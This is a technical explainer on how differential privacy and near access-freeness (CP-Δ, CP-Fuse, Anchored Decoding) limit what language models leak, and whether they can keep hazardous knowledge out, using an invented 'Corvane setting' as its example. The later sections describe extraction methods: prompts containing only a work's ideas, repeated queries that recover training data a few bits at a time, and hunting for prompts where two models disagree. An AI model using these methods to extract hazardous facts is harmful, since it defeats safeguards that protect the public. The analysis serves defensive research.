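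In a simple case, every record takes part in every step, with just enough noise to give one record ε = 2 and δ = 10^−10. One record can then shift the accumulated result by about a third of the noise's standard deviation, and m records can shift it m times as far. For the fact with a baseline of 1 in 1,000, the exact limit is about 1.8% with three records, 3.9% with four and more than half with ten. A fact in three or four records is therefore far better protected than the formula implies. The protection still becomes negligible with enough records, and a well-known fact may appear in thousands.

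### Why information does not come in separate records

Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* that facts in ordinary language are usually spread over many records, because people write to pass information on.

In the main example from Brown and colleagues, Alice texts Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob asks who will have custody of the children, and later tells Charlie the news. Deleting everything Alice wrote leaves both of Bob's messages, and deleting her whole conversation with Bob still leaves his message to Charlie. The question about custody doesn't mention a divorce, so a program would need some understanding of family life to connect the two. Even a number with a fixed format can escape a search, since a writer can spell out the digits. The person a secret belongs to may also have written none of the text that reveals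 it. In emails from the energy company Enron, for example, Brown and colleagues found that an employee had sent a colleague the social security number of the employee's wife.

What the guarantee protects therefore depends on what counts as a record. Developers have used words, sentences, documents and everything written by one user. Words and sentences suit the training software, but removing one of them hides little beyond a password or an identity number. Brown and colleagues think a user's whole text is closer to what the inventors of differential privacy intended, and Google's blog post on *VaultGemma* also recommends it where data can be clearly matched to users. Web pages usually cannot be matched this way. Even if they could, protecting everything Alice wrote would not hide her divorce if Bob had written about it too.

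Brown and colleagues conclude that there is no number of people beyond which a secret stops being sensitive. They reject the assumption implicit in group privacy that information shared by more people needs less protection. Their example is the Panama Papers, leaked financial files that more than 300 journalists discussed for a year before publishing anything. The journalists' emails repeated the same secret in different words, so removing duplicates from the data would not have helped much.

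The number of times a hazardous fact occurs in training data is a poor measure of how easy it is to find. If a fact is on fifty websites, a determined person can probably find it without a model, which is some reason to worry less about a model revealing it. But those copies may be in obscure archives or in languages the person can't read, and the model may connect them with the rest of a procedure.

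Brown and colleagues propose training only on text that its writers meant for the public. That would protect Alice, but it would do much less about hazardous knowledge, because scientists publish some of it in journals for anyone to read.

Differentially private training reportedly usually leaks less information than the proofs allow, so it might keep a model from revealing facts found in many documents even where group privacy gives no meaningful guarantee. Recent experiments suggest that it sometimes does.

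### What private training does to facts

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write Wikipedia articles from their titles. The titles covered artificial intelligence, science and a random selection of other subjects. A second model split each generated article into single claims and checked them against the real article. The FactScore is the share of claims that the second model finds supported.

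| Average FactScore (%) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 27.7 |
| Science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 39.1 |
| Random selection | 22.0 | 26.6 | 28.7 | 17.6 |

The most striking result is in the science row, where VaultGemma and the older GPT-2 did about equally well. The articles date from after 2020, so VaultGemma had probably trained on them, while GPT-2 could not have. None of the comparisons is perfectly matched, since Gemma 3 used different training data and Gemma 2 is twice VaultGemma's size, but VaultGemma trailed every ordinary Gemma model on all three sets.

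A second experiment controlled the data better. Ramesh and colleagues took GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters, and trained it further on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 on AI and 231 on science that did not exist when GPT-J's original training data was collected.

| Average FactScore (%) | Before further training | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
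| AI | 32.9 | 31.6 | 33.8 | 37.7 |
| Science | 52.1 | 53.5 | 53.6 | 56.1 |

At ε = 8, private training on the new articles did not improve the model's writing about AI, even though the articles overlapped in subject and a private model could in principle learn from several at once. On science, private training produced a little over a third of the usual gain. These differences are small, and the uncertainty on each average is around four points either way, but the ordering supports the view that private training keeps out much of what is new. By the simple formula, a guarantee of ε = 8 for one record gives no meaningful bound for a 1-in-1,000 fact, even when only that record contains it.

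The private models still answered questions about material they had failed to learn. Asked about AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes algorithms, the model trained with ε = 16 described a first-person shooter game. On articles where both this model and the non-private one had scored at least 50%, human reviewers found support in the source for 32% of the private model's claims and 54% of the non-private model's. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to noise in training, which spreads probability more evenly across possible next words and so makes wrong ones more likely. Someone seeking a dangerous procedure might therefore get a fluent but useless answer, though a person able to test answers could keep asking until a correct one came up.

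Private further training also left GPT-J's older knowledge almost untouched, so it would probably not remove hazardous knowledge from ordinary pretraining either.

### How often a fact must recur

In the most direct test, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a country called Zephyria, so that no model could have learned them beforehand. Training took 15 passes through the data. Each fact occurred 1, 3, 7, 15, 30 or 60 times per pass, with five facts at each frequency. They counted a frequency as sufficient if the model gave the right answers an average probability of at least 0.5.

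Without differential privacy, a GPT-2 that had already learned English could learn a fact from one occurrence per pass through the training data. At ε = 30, it needed 60 occurrences. At ε = 13 and ε ≈ 6, it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 900 times over the whole run. A GPT-2 that started from random weights did worse. It needed 30 occurrences at ε = 1,311, which is hardly a guarantee, and learned nothing at stricter settings.

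The paper gives the threshold for the pretrained model at ε = 1,311 as 30 occurrences in one place and 7 in another. The lower figure fits better with the "stark gap" it reports between the two models, since the random model needed 30. Either way, the number of repetitions needed rises steeply as the privacy budget shrinks.

These results show much stronger protection than the proof guarantees. If each occurrence of a fact is a record, group privacy for 60 records at ε = 13 gives a factor of e^780, a number with 339 digits. That bound would allow the model to recite every fact perfectly, yet it learned none of them. The noise hides a fact whenever it is much larger than the combined signal from all the records that contain the fact, and this can happen with far more records than the worst-case bound can usefully cover.

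But the thresholds probably don't apply to large models. The experiment used batches of 64 records, whereas VaultGemma used batches of about 518,000, so the experiment's noise was far larger relative to each batch and may have damaged everything the model was learning. VaultGemma, with a stricter ε of 2, still reproduced 7.6% of the frequently repeated passages that Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested.

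One of those passages contained a SHA-1 hash, a string of 40 characters that looks random. Diwan and colleagues show that VaultGemma, given the first half of the hash, completed the second. The chance of guessing those 20 characters is about 1 in 10^24. If the hash had occurred in only five records, group privacy would have capped the probability of this completion at about 4 in 10 million, so the hash almost certainly occurred in more. A model can therefore memorize an arbitrary fact despite private training if enough pages copy it.

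The extra protection also varies between models with the same guarantee. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Privacy Variance*, fine-tuned language models with DP-SGD to the same ε and δ but with different training settings, and found that the models memorised significantly different amounts. A developer could test a particular model for the extra protection, but would again be relying on an audit.

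A developer concerned with misuse wants a model to keep rare harmless facts, such as the side effects of an uncommon drug, and to lose dangerous facts, however common. DP-SGD does not distinguish between the two, so even when adding noise provides real extra protection, the model loses the rare drug facts before the common dangerous ones.

### Treating the hazardous corpus as one record

The problem comes from counting records separately, so an obvious fix is to count them together. The developer lists every document that contains hazardous knowledge and treats the whole list as a single record. The definition then compares the model with one trained without any of the listed documents. The factor is e^ε however many documents the list contains, and if the list is complete, the baseline is also low.

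DP-SGD can limit the combined effect of hazardous documents with one change. The program adds the gradients of all the hazardous documents in a batch and clips the total to length C, instead of clipping each gradient separately. Together, those documents then move the model no further than one ordinary record could.

Each of VaultGemma's records had about a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in a given batch, and this low chance provided much of the record's protection. But a list of 10,000 records, sampled independently, would have at least one member in about a third of all batches. To compensate, the developer would have to add much more noise or arrange for the whole list to enter batches together, and only rarely.

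Once the developer has a list of the documents, private training seems to offer little advantage over deleting them. Deletion makes the model identical to the comparison model and needs no noise. Private training is worth considering only if the documents also teach something useful, but clipping ten thousand of them to the weight of one loses most of that too.

A more refined version protects the secret part of each document and lets the model learn the rest. Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues designed it for companies that train models on their own files (*Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training*, 2025). In their example, a trading firm wants a coding assistant for all its staff that won't reveal one team's trading methods to another. The firm lists its secrets, records which files contain each one, and defines what counts as changing only the secret in a file. For each secret, it also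 sets a prior probability p, the best chance of guessing the secret without the model, and a limit r on the chance of guessing it after seeing the model.

For the Corvane setting, one can imagine 10,000 versions of the training data, identical except that each gives a different number wherever the setting appears. An attacker sees a model trained on one version and guesses which version it was. A blind guess succeeds with probability p = 1/10,000, and the developer might choose to limit the attacker's chance of success to r = 1%. Ganesh and colleagues prove that this limit holds if the KL divergence between the models from any two versions is at most the divergence between two biased coins, one landing heads 1% of the time and the other 0.01%. This is about 0.05 bits for the entire training run. The model may still learn that the press has a pressure dial, how to clean it, and even that there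 is a secret setting.

This suits hazardous knowledge better than ordinary differential privacy because it does not try to hide membership. It also lets the developer protect some secrets more strongly than others. A secret that appears in many files needs more noise, so the training program gives lower sampling weights to files that would expose a secret too often. In the paper's experiments, this cut the noise by a factor of about eight and the test loss by about 7.5%, compared with private training on the whole dataset.

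Ganesh and colleagues call identifying the secrets and the files that contain them "perhaps the most challenging part" of using their definition, and leave it as an open problem. They did not test any method for it, since nobody can publish a dataset of real secrets. For computer code, they suggest clues such as which libraries a file imports and which teams have edited it. A web page about chemistry has no comparable clues for finding every other page that contains the same fact. The rule for changing only the secret is also unclear outside simple cases. A four-digit secret has 10,000 possible values, but a laboratory method has no agreed list of alternatives that would fit into all the papers that mention it.

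Brown and colleagues had already considered protecting secrets instead of records and described it as the ideal, but they recognised that it requires someone to judge which information is sensitive. The guarantee then depends on that judgement being right. A great attraction of ordinary differential privacy is that it protects every record without requiring this judgement.

Missing just a few documents can weaken or remove the guarantee. Suppose the developer treats the listed documents as one record and gives every record ε = 2. Each missed document that states the Corvane setting counts as another record, so the simple formula gives a limit of about 30% with three missed and no limit with four. If a thousand documents contain the setting, the search has to find at least 997 of them, whatever their wording or language. Tighter accounting would allow a few more misses. The searchers would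 need enough expertise to recognise dangerous material in any form, and the finished list would be worth stealing.

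## Near access-freeness as closeness to a model that never saw the material

Differential privacy limits how much a model can learn from a document, while near access-freeness (NAF) lets the model learn all of it but limits what the model can output. Vyas and colleagues based the definition on copyright law. In the United States, someone who sues for infringement has to prove that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. Two poets who independently write the same poem have not infringed each other's copyright. By the same reasoning, a model that never trained on a work can reproduce it only by coincidence, and NAF requires the deployed model to behave almost like a model that never trained on the work.

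### The definition and its bound

For each protected work C, the developer names a safe model, trained without access to C. Write safe_C(y | x) for the probability that the safe model answers prompt x with output y, and p(y | x) for the same probability under the model in use. The model in use is k-near access-free if, for every protected work C and every prompt x,

Δ(p(· | x) ‖ safe_C(· | x)) ≤ k.

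Δ measures the gap between the two distributions, and can be either maximum divergence or KL divergence. With maximum divergence, the bound on events takes two lines to prove. No log ratio exceeds k, so every output y satisfies

p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(y | x).

Adding this up over all the outputs that belong to an event E gives

p(E | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(E | x).

The event can be any set of outputs. For example, the event "the answer gives the Corvane setting" includes paraphrases, translations and numbers spelled out, so the bound does not depend on wording. The bound is low only if the safe model is unlikely to give the setting.

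### Differences from differential privacy

Differential privacy and NAF both limit a ratio of probabilities. Differential privacy takes those probabilities over the randomness of training, so a rare bad training run is still possible. NAF takes them only over one finished model's random choice of words, so its guarantee applies to every training run but doesn't protect against someone who has the weights.

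NAF also limits the ratio in only one direction. The model in use must not be much more likely than the safe model to output a work, but it may be much less likely. Vyas and colleagues show why this matters with two models that differ only in how they treat two pictures. Each model outputs the picture it trained on 1% of the time and the other picture 0.01% of the time. A third model that takes the lower probability for each picture outputs each one about 0.0101% of the time, only 1.01 times as often as the model that never saw it. If the limit also applied in the other direction, any model's probability of outputting some picture would differ from that of one of the two models by a factor of at least 10.

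This one-sidedness lets a developer achieve NAF by combining ordinary models, without adding noise. Differential privacy is the stronger requirement. If a system protects each answer with differential privacy at ε = 2, it is also near access-free, with k of about 2.9 bits relative to the same system trained without the work. A near access-free model need not be differentially private at all.

### Combining two models

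For each protected work, a developer could train a safe model on all the data except that work, but a large dataset would require millions of training runs. Vyas and colleagues need only two runs because they split the data into two halves, or shards, and train one model on each. If every work appears in only one record, then for any given work, one of the two models was trained without it. They then have to build a model that stays close to both.

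Call the two models q₁ and q₂. The paper's CP-Δ method (CP stands for copy protection) combines them in one of two ways:

p(y | x) = min(q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)) / Z, for maximum divergence,

p(y | x) = √(q₁(y | x) × q₂(y | x)) / Z, for KL divergence.

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The minimum never exceeds either model's probability, so p is at most q₁/Z and at most q₂/Z, and k is log₂(1/Z). For the geometric mean, k is at most 2 log₂(1/Z).

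The paper's main example has two protected works, one in each shard. Each model reproduces the work in its shard half the time and otherwise samples from a distribution the two models share.

| Output | q₁ | q₂ | Minimum | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Work 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything else | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Both models copy half the time, and the combined model never does. The minimums add up to 0.5, so k is 1 bit, which is exactly the gap between the combined model and each original model. The geometric mean gives the same combined model here, but its formula only guarantees a gap of at most 2 bits.

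When the minimum is used, Z is the overlap between the two models' distributions. An overlap of 1% gives k of about 6.6 bits, and if the models have no outputs in common, no near access-free model exists for any finite k. The overlap therefore determines k for each prompt, and the developer doesn't choose it. A questioner can look for prompts on which the two models disagree.

The paper's other method, CP-k, lets the developer set a threshold, k. It starts from any model, such as one trained on all the data, and uses q₁ and q₂ only as checks. The program draws an answer from the main model and computes how many times more likely it is under that model than under q₁ and under q₂. If the log of either ratio exceeds k, the program discards the answer and draws again. When it accepts a share ν of the answers, the guarantee is k + log₂(1/ν) bits, and each accepted answer takes 1/ν draws on average.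 A threshold that rejects half of all answers therefore adds only one bit to k, but it can change the model's behaviour considerably.

### The first experiments

Vyas and colleagues tried CP-k on a small image generator. They added copies of two pictures to CIFAR-10's training images until the copies made up about 2% of the data, and the generator learned to reproduce both. The log ratios of its outputs formed two clusters, one consisting entirely of copies. A threshold of 500 bits, which fell between the clusters, rejected 3.5% of the outputs, and none of 2,000 images from the corrected model was a copy.

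A guarantee of 501 bits allows a model to be up to 2^501 times as likely to produce a given output as a model that never saw the material. This can still rule out nearly all exact copying of a small photograph, which contains far more than 501 bits of information. Vyas and colleagues estimate that a model that never saw the photograph would copy it exactly with probability around 2^−7680, which would put the guaranteed limit below 2^−7000. This limit only covers copies that match pixel for pixel.

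For text, they trained one pair of models with 125 million parameters each and another with 350 million each. The two models in each pair were trained on separate parts of a web dataset and combined one token at a time. The combined models predicted text slightly better than their components. For the larger pair, the loss fell from 3.20 to 3.16 with the minimum and to 3.13 with the geometric mean. The average k per token was 7% of the token's entropy (a measure of its unpredictability) with the minimum and 1.7% with the geometric mean. If every token were like the average, a passage's baseline would shrink with length much faster than the total allowance grew, and copying a long passage would be extremely unlikely. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption will not strictly hold. It is most likely to fail for memorised passages, and the text experiment did not measure copying.

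### Works that appear in many records

If a work can appear in up to m records, Vyas and colleagues use m + 1 shards instead of two, so that at least one shard has no copy. The combined model takes the minimum over all m + 1 models. This method has an advantage over a secret-protecting version of differential privacy, which needs a list of the hazardous documents. With sharding, the developer needs only an upper limit on the number of records that contain the material.

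The computation required rises quickly with m. For a fact in a thousand records, the developer would have to train 1,001 models and run all of them for every token of an answer. If the models split VaultGemma's 13 trillion training tokens, each would get about 13 billion. Models trained on so little data would be weak, and taking the minimum of so many models' probabilities would probably leave little overlap. Vyas and colleagues suggest grouping works by content or author so that related ones are in the same shard. That reduces the number of shards, but someone has to recognise which documents are related.

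With too few shards, the method fails without warning. Suppose the service manual is in one half of the data and a forum post with the Corvane setting is in the other. Both models answer 4719 with probability 0.9, so the combined model does too. Its measured k may be close to zero because the two models agree, but neither is safe with respect to the setting. This hardly matters for copyright, since nobody owns an idea that many authors express in their own words, but hazardous knowledge ordinarily appears in several sources like this.

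### Why combining token by token can still copy

There are far too many possible answers for a computer to take a minimum over all of them, so Vyas and colleagues suggest applying CP-Δ to each token separately. The allowance for the whole answer is then the sum of the small allowances for its tokens.

Suppose q₁ has memorised a 50-token passage and gives each of its tokens a probability of 0.999, while q₂ gives each one 0.2, and that there is only one alternative token at each step. The minimums are 0.2 for the memorised token and 0.001 for the alternative, so after division by their sum the memorised token has a probability of 0.995. The combined model recites the whole passage 78% of the time, although q₂ would do so about once in 10^35 tries. No step breaks the rule. Each step uses 2.3 bits, so all 50 use about 116 bits, which is almost enough to raise the passage's probability from its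 value under q₂ to 1. The geometric mean does better in this example, but still recites the passage about 5% of the time.

Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, address this by taking into account the text already generated. Their method, CP-Fuse, also mixes two models trained on separate data, but changes the weights at every token to minimise the larger of the two divergences, counting all the text so far. They prove a balancing property: if the text so far is more likely under q₁ than under q₂, the next token comes either from q₂ alone or from a mixture that makes the two models' expected log probabilities equal. A passage that only q₁ has memorised soon makes the text much more likely under q₁, so the method shifts weight to q₂.

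Abad and colleagues tested CP-Fuse on models they had deliberately trained to copy heavily. They fine-tuned each model for 50 passes on 3,000 examples, using Llama 2 7B for prose and StarCoder 7B for code, then prompted it with the start of each example. The table shows how many characters matched exactly, averaged over the worst 5% of outputs, for examples in the first half of the data.

| Model | Python code | Maths abstracts | Stories |
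|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on these examples | 1,470 | 1,398 | 1,316 |
| Trained only on the other half | 43 | 42 | 26 |
| Geometric mean, token by token | 273 | 342 | 37 |
| CP-Fuse | 70 | 56 | 28 |

CP-Fuse comes close to the model that never saw the examples, while the simple geometric mean still copies long stretches of code and abstracts. The plagiarism detector JPlag scored the geometric mean's worst code outputs at 1, the maximum, and CP-Fuse's at 0.03. Quality hardly changed. CP-Fuse solved 47% of the problems in one programming test, compared with 43% and 42% for the two original models, and its stories were as fluent as theirs. Giving CP-Fuse longer openings of the memorised stories barely increased exact copying.

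However, the balancing property does not set a limit on the probability of copying. CP-Fuse minimizes the divergence at each step but does not guarantee any particular k. Its protection also depends on no protected material appearing in both halves, so a widely repeated fact would pass through it just as the Corvane setting passes through CP-Δ.

### Anchored Decoding

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) replaces the two equal halves with a small safe model, trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, and a large, capable "risky" model trained on everything. The developer sets a total budget K for how far each answer may diverge from the safe model, and does not retrain the large one.

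At each token, the program finds the distribution closest to the risky model's among those whose KL divergence from the safe model is within the current allowance. The solution is a weighted geometric mean of the two models' distributions, with weights found by a short numerical search. If the risky model is already within the allowance, the program uses its distribution unchanged. KL divergences add up across an answer's tokens, so if the allowances total at most K, the whole answer satisfies NAF with budget K.

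Two refinements decide how much of the budget is available at each token. Prefix debt reduces the budget when the prompt looks familiar to the risky model. The program compares how likely each token of the prompt is under the two models, averages the five largest log ratios in the risky model's favour, and subtracts the result from the budget. He and colleagues found that copying usually starts near the beginning of an answer, which is when the debt has most effect. Banking carries unused budget forward. With a basic allowance of k per token, the allowance at token t, counting from zero, is

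k_t = max(0, (t + 1)k − divergence used so far − prefix debt).

For example, if k = 1.5 and the prefix debt is 4, the first two tokens come from the safe model alone. The third has an allowance of 0.5. If it uses 0.1 of that, the fourth has an allowance of 1.9. These amounts are in nats, the natural-logarithm unit, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

The researchers tested six pairs of models on passages from 16 copyrighted novels and on requests for biographies. Each pair combined a safe model (Comma 7B or the new TinyComma 1.8B) with a risky one (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B or Llama 4 Scout). Only TinyComma and Llama 3.1 split text into the same tokens, so the other five pairs used a byte-level version of the method. The table gives results for TinyComma with Llama 3.1. A language model scored fluency from 1 to 5 and checked the claims in each biography against search results.

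| Budget per token (nats) | Longest copied run (words) | Fluency | Supported claims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe model alone | 1.7 | 3.02 | 9.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 3.52 | 24.1 |
| 1.5 | 1.7 | 3.86 | 48.3 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 4.01 | 52.7 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 4.02 | 53.3 |
| 10 | 5.8 | 4.02 | 53.5 |
| 20 | 10.6 | 4.05 | 53.7 |
| Risky model alone | 10.7 | 4.04 | 52.0 |

At 1.5 nats per token, copying is about as rare as in the safe model, and the text is nearly as fluent and accurate as the large model's. For each of the six pairs, settings that removed at least three-quarters of the excess copying achieved, at best, a fluency above 4 and between 48% and 56% of claims supported. CP-Fuse did worse on this first pair, with 19.8% of claims supported, but it was designed for two models of similar ability.

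The method also adds little computation. Adding TinyComma increases the arithmetic by about 2.6% and makes Llama 3.1 about 1.1 times slower. The byte version is about 1.5 times slower, and computing the prefix debt increases the wait for the first byte from about 0.19 seconds to 3.6 seconds.

### Average and worst-case limits

Anchored Decoding normally limits KL divergence, which is an average, so its guarantee can be much weaker than the budget suggests. Suppose the budget is 50 bits and a passage has probability 2^−300 under the safe model (for example, 50 tokens at six bits each). Limiting maximum divergence to 50 bits would keep the chance of copying the passage to at most 2^50 × 2^−300 = 2^−250, but limiting only KL divergence to 50 bits allows a chance as high as about 17%.

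To derive that figure, sort all outputs into two groups, copies and everything else. Grouping outputs can only reduce the divergence, so if p is the probability of copying and b is the baseline,

p log₂(p/b) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − b)) ≤ K.

The uncertainty about a yes-or-no event is at most one bit, so the left side is at least p log₂(1/b) − 1. Rearranging gives

p ≤ (K + 1)/log₂(1/b) = 51/300 = 17%.

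The weakness is in the guarantee itself, not just the proof. A model that recites the passage one time in six and otherwise behaves exactly like the safe model has a KL divergence of about 49.3 bits, which is within the budget.

For KL divergence, Vyas and colleagues add the assumption that the log ratios stay within a fraction t of their average except with probability δ. This rules out the one-in-six model, whose log ratio is about 297 bits for the passage and slightly below zero for everything else, so that no output is near the average of about 50 bits. Unless t is at least 5, δ has to be at least one-sixth. If the log ratios did stay within 20% of 50 bits except once in a million answers, the chance of producing the passage would be at most 2^60 × 2^−300 + 10^−6, or practically one in a million.

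An answer's log ratio is the sum of its tokens' log ratios, so it would cluster around its average if the tokens were almost independent. Memorisation makes them dependent, because a model that has started to recite a passage tends to continue. The two clusters in the image experiment are a clear case of this. The assumption is therefore least reliable when a model recites memorised material, which is when the guarantee matters.

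Anchored Decoding is safer than its KL guarantee alone implies. He and colleagues prove that its budget holds along every possible answer, not just on average. The one-in-six model would break this rule, since reciting the passage uses about 300 bits. Suppose the budget is 50 bits along every answer and each token of the passage has a baseline probability of 2^−6. A model then maximizes its chance of reciting the passage by giving each token a probability of about 0.31, which makes the probability of the whole passage less than 10^−25. Even at the tested setting of 1.5 nats per token, the limit is about 10^−14.

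The benefit disappears when one token holds nearly all the information, because the limit for a 50-bit budget then returns to about 17%. A short decisive fact is close to this case. At 1.5 nats per token and with no prefix debt, a model that has matched the safe model for six tokens has accumulated a budget of 10.5 nats by the seventh, which is more than the 9.2 nats needed to state a four-digit setting with certainty.

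He and colleagues also derive a version that limits the maximum divergence instead of the average. It caps each token's probability at e^(k_t) times its probability under the safe model. In their tests, this version's text was more fluent for a given reduction in copying but made fewer correct claims. They prefer limiting the average for copyright, because courts look for substantial similarity and a single highly probable token matters little. A developer worried about hazardous knowledge would have good reason to limit the maximum.

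### A safe model for hazardous knowledge

For hazardous knowledge, the safe model would have to be unable to reveal the knowledge in any wording. Splitting the data in half doesn't produce such a model when the knowledge is in both halves. TinyComma and Comma don't qualify either, because a text's licence is unrelated to whether its contents are dangerous. Vyas and colleagues also mention training the safe model on a small dataset that people have carefully checked, or on text written before the protected work existed. Using only older text could work for a dangerous discovery with a known date, as long as the model could not work out the discovery from older science.

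The closest existing candidates for an anchor model are the models that O'Brien et al. trained on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. They built these models as safeguards in their own right, not as anchors for a larger model. He et al. suggest that their method could enforce safety policies, but they tested it only on copyright.

Their results suggest that it would not transfer easily. They deliberately preserve facts, because copyright does not protect facts. When asked for a biography of the singer IU, TinyComma described an American man. With a budget of 1 nat per token, which allowed almost no copying from novels, the combined model correctly described a South Korean singer and actress. On a programming test, TinyComma solved 1.8% of the problems, Llama 3.1 solved 50.6%, and the combined model solved 48.8% with a budget of 1.5 nats per token. A budget that lets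 through nearly all of a skill that the safe model lacks would probably let through a dangerous skill too.

A smaller budget would block more of this, but it would also block harmless knowledge. He and colleagues note that a large gap between the two models can indicate either copying or a rare fact that the small model never learned. As the budget grew, accuracy in their biographies recovered more slowly for obscure people than for famous ones.

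A safe model that matched the large one in everything except the hazardous knowledge would largely solve this problem, because the two would agree on almost every harmless question and even a tiny budget would barely reduce quality. But a developer who had such a model could release it and would hardly need the large one. NAF is therefore most useful when a developer can afford to train only a small safe model, and when the hazardous material takes many more bits to express than the harmless abilities that the large model adds, as a long protocol might.

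## Where near access-freeness fails for short facts, tailored prompts and repeated queries

Near access-freeness protects a text when k is small compared with the number of bits a model would need to produce that text by chance. A long passage needs many bits because most of its words could have been different, but a short fact needs few bits, even if it is the only dangerous part of a document.

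### Short facts

A secret with 1,024 equally likely values has no protection once k reaches 10 bits, just as the Corvane setting has none at about 13.3 bits. To keep the chance of revealing the secret below 1%, k would have to be under about 3.4 bits.

The guarantees in published experiments are much larger than that.

| Content or guarantee | Bits |
|---|---|
| The right answer out of four | 2 |
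| A secret with 1,024 values | 10 |
| The Corvane setting | 13.3 |
| A very predictable 50-token stretch of unseen prose | 70 |
| Anchored Decoding's budget for 200 tokens, at 1.5 nats each | 433 |
| The guarantee in the CP-k image experiment | 501 |
| An exact copy of a small photograph | 7,680 |

A guarantee of 501 bits is strong for the photograph and useless for everything above it in the table. Anchored Decoding releases its budget gradually, so an answer can't use 433 bits at once, but stating the Corvane setting takes only 3% of the total. Small per-token allowances also add up. When Vyas and colleagues combined their two larger language models token by token, k averaged 0.228 bits per token. At that rate, an answer passes 10 bits after 44 tokens, or about two sentences.

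The guarantee therefore favours long text over short text, whether or not either is dangerous.

### Expression and idea

This suits copyright law, which in the United States protects an author's expression but excludes any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery". *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the rule with an 1879 case about bookkeeping. The Supreme Court allowed an accountant named Baker to publish a book on an improved bookkeeping system that drew heavily on the charts and explanations in an earlier book by Selden, because nobody owned the system itself. Most of what makes a document hazardous falls under the same exclusions, so someone who wrote up a dangerous laboratory method could not use copyright to stop others from explaining it in their own words.

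Elkin-Koren and colleagues argue that differential privacy and near access-freeness fit copyright badly. The guarantees are too strict because they limit a work's influence on the output even when the model takes only facts and ideas from it. They are also too lenient because protected expression can reach a model through other works. For example, Andy Warhol made 16 pictures from Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of the singer Prince. A model trained on Warhol's pictures could reproduce Goldsmith's expression even if her photograph were removed from the training data.

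The strictness of near access-freeness would be welcome for hazardous knowledge if k were small enough to protect short facts. Its leniency is a more serious problem for hazardous knowledge than for copyright, because a fact can appear in many more documents than a photograph can.

An experiment by He and colleagues suggests that methods designed for copyright affect facts least. They used 180 prompts of each of three kinds: openings from copyrighted novels, requests for biographies, and recent story prompts from Reddit. At each step of the answer, they measured how far the large model's distribution was from the safe model's. Very large gaps were most common for the novels and rare for the other two. Anchored Decoding limits these gaps, so it changes memorised prose much more than biographical facts.

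A developer might try to build the distinction into the safe model, for example by training it on the Corvane manual with the setting removed. Elkin-Koren and colleagues show that this is difficult when there are several safe models. A near access-free model must stay close to all of them, so it can't give an answer to which any one of them assigns a very low probability. If the safe model for some other document wasn't trained on the manual, the near access-free model loses the manual's harmless cleaning instructions too, so every safe model would need to contain the same harmless information.

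### Prompts that contain only the ideas

CP-Δ, which combines two models trained on separate halves of the data, does not always keep k small enough to prevent copying of long works, because k can be large on prompts where the two models disagree. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) uses this to prove that a model built with CP-Δ can reproduce a whole work from a prompt that contains only the work's unprotected ideas.

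The proof builds on an observation by Thomas Steinke and uses an artificial training method, which trains an ordinary model and adds a lookup table. The table lists every work in the training data under a description of its ideas. When a prompt matches a description, the combined model returns that work word for word. Otherwise the ordinary model answers. In Cohen's example, a request for rhyming advice about getting on in life and coping with fear and loneliness could return the whole of *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* by Dr. Seuss.

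Suppose the developer splits the data in two, with the Corvane manual in the first half only, and trains a model of this kind on each half. When a user asks for the setting, the first model looks it up and the second guesses.

| Answer | First model | Second model | Minimum | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4719 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| All other settings | 0 | 0.9999 | 0 | 0 |

The first model gives every answer except 4719 a probability of zero, so the minimum is also zero for those answers. Only 4719 has a minimum above zero, and although it is tiny, dividing by the total raises it to 1. The same happens with a whole book if the second model gives the book a probability above zero and no other work in the data has the same description.

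This does not contradict the theorem of Vyas and colleagues. Here k is log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits, and the inequality correctly gives a limit of 100%. For a book, k would be as large as the number of bits in the book. The developer could monitor k and refuse to answer when it is too high. CP-k does roughly this by discarding answers whose probability ratios exceed a threshold. Cohen notes that CP-k sometimes rejects every answer from a model like this and never finishes. The user then gets no answer, which is inconvenient but reveals nothing.

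Real models are seldom so certain, and a little uncertainty changes the result considerably. If the first model gives 4719 a probability of 0.999 and spreads the rest over the other settings, the combined model answers correctly 9% of the time. If both models can also say they don't know, and the first does so 1% of the time and the second 99%, the combined model gives the setting only about once in 10,000 tries, because the two models now share another answer. The failure is worst when one model is certain and the two have almost no other answers in common, as can happen with heavily memorised material.

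### A few bits per answer

Cohen's second theorem covers models that satisfy the guarantee with the same fixed k on every prompt. A safe model might ignore its prompt and return five random bits, so that each five-bit string has a probability of 1/32. A model that always returns one particular string is 32 times as likely to produce it as the safe model, which a guarantee of k = 5 allows. The model can treat each prompt as a position in its training data and return the five bits stored there. It satisfies the guarantee on every prompt, yet someone who asks for each position in turn recovers the entire training set. The Corvane setting fits into 14 bits, so three prompts are enough to recover it.

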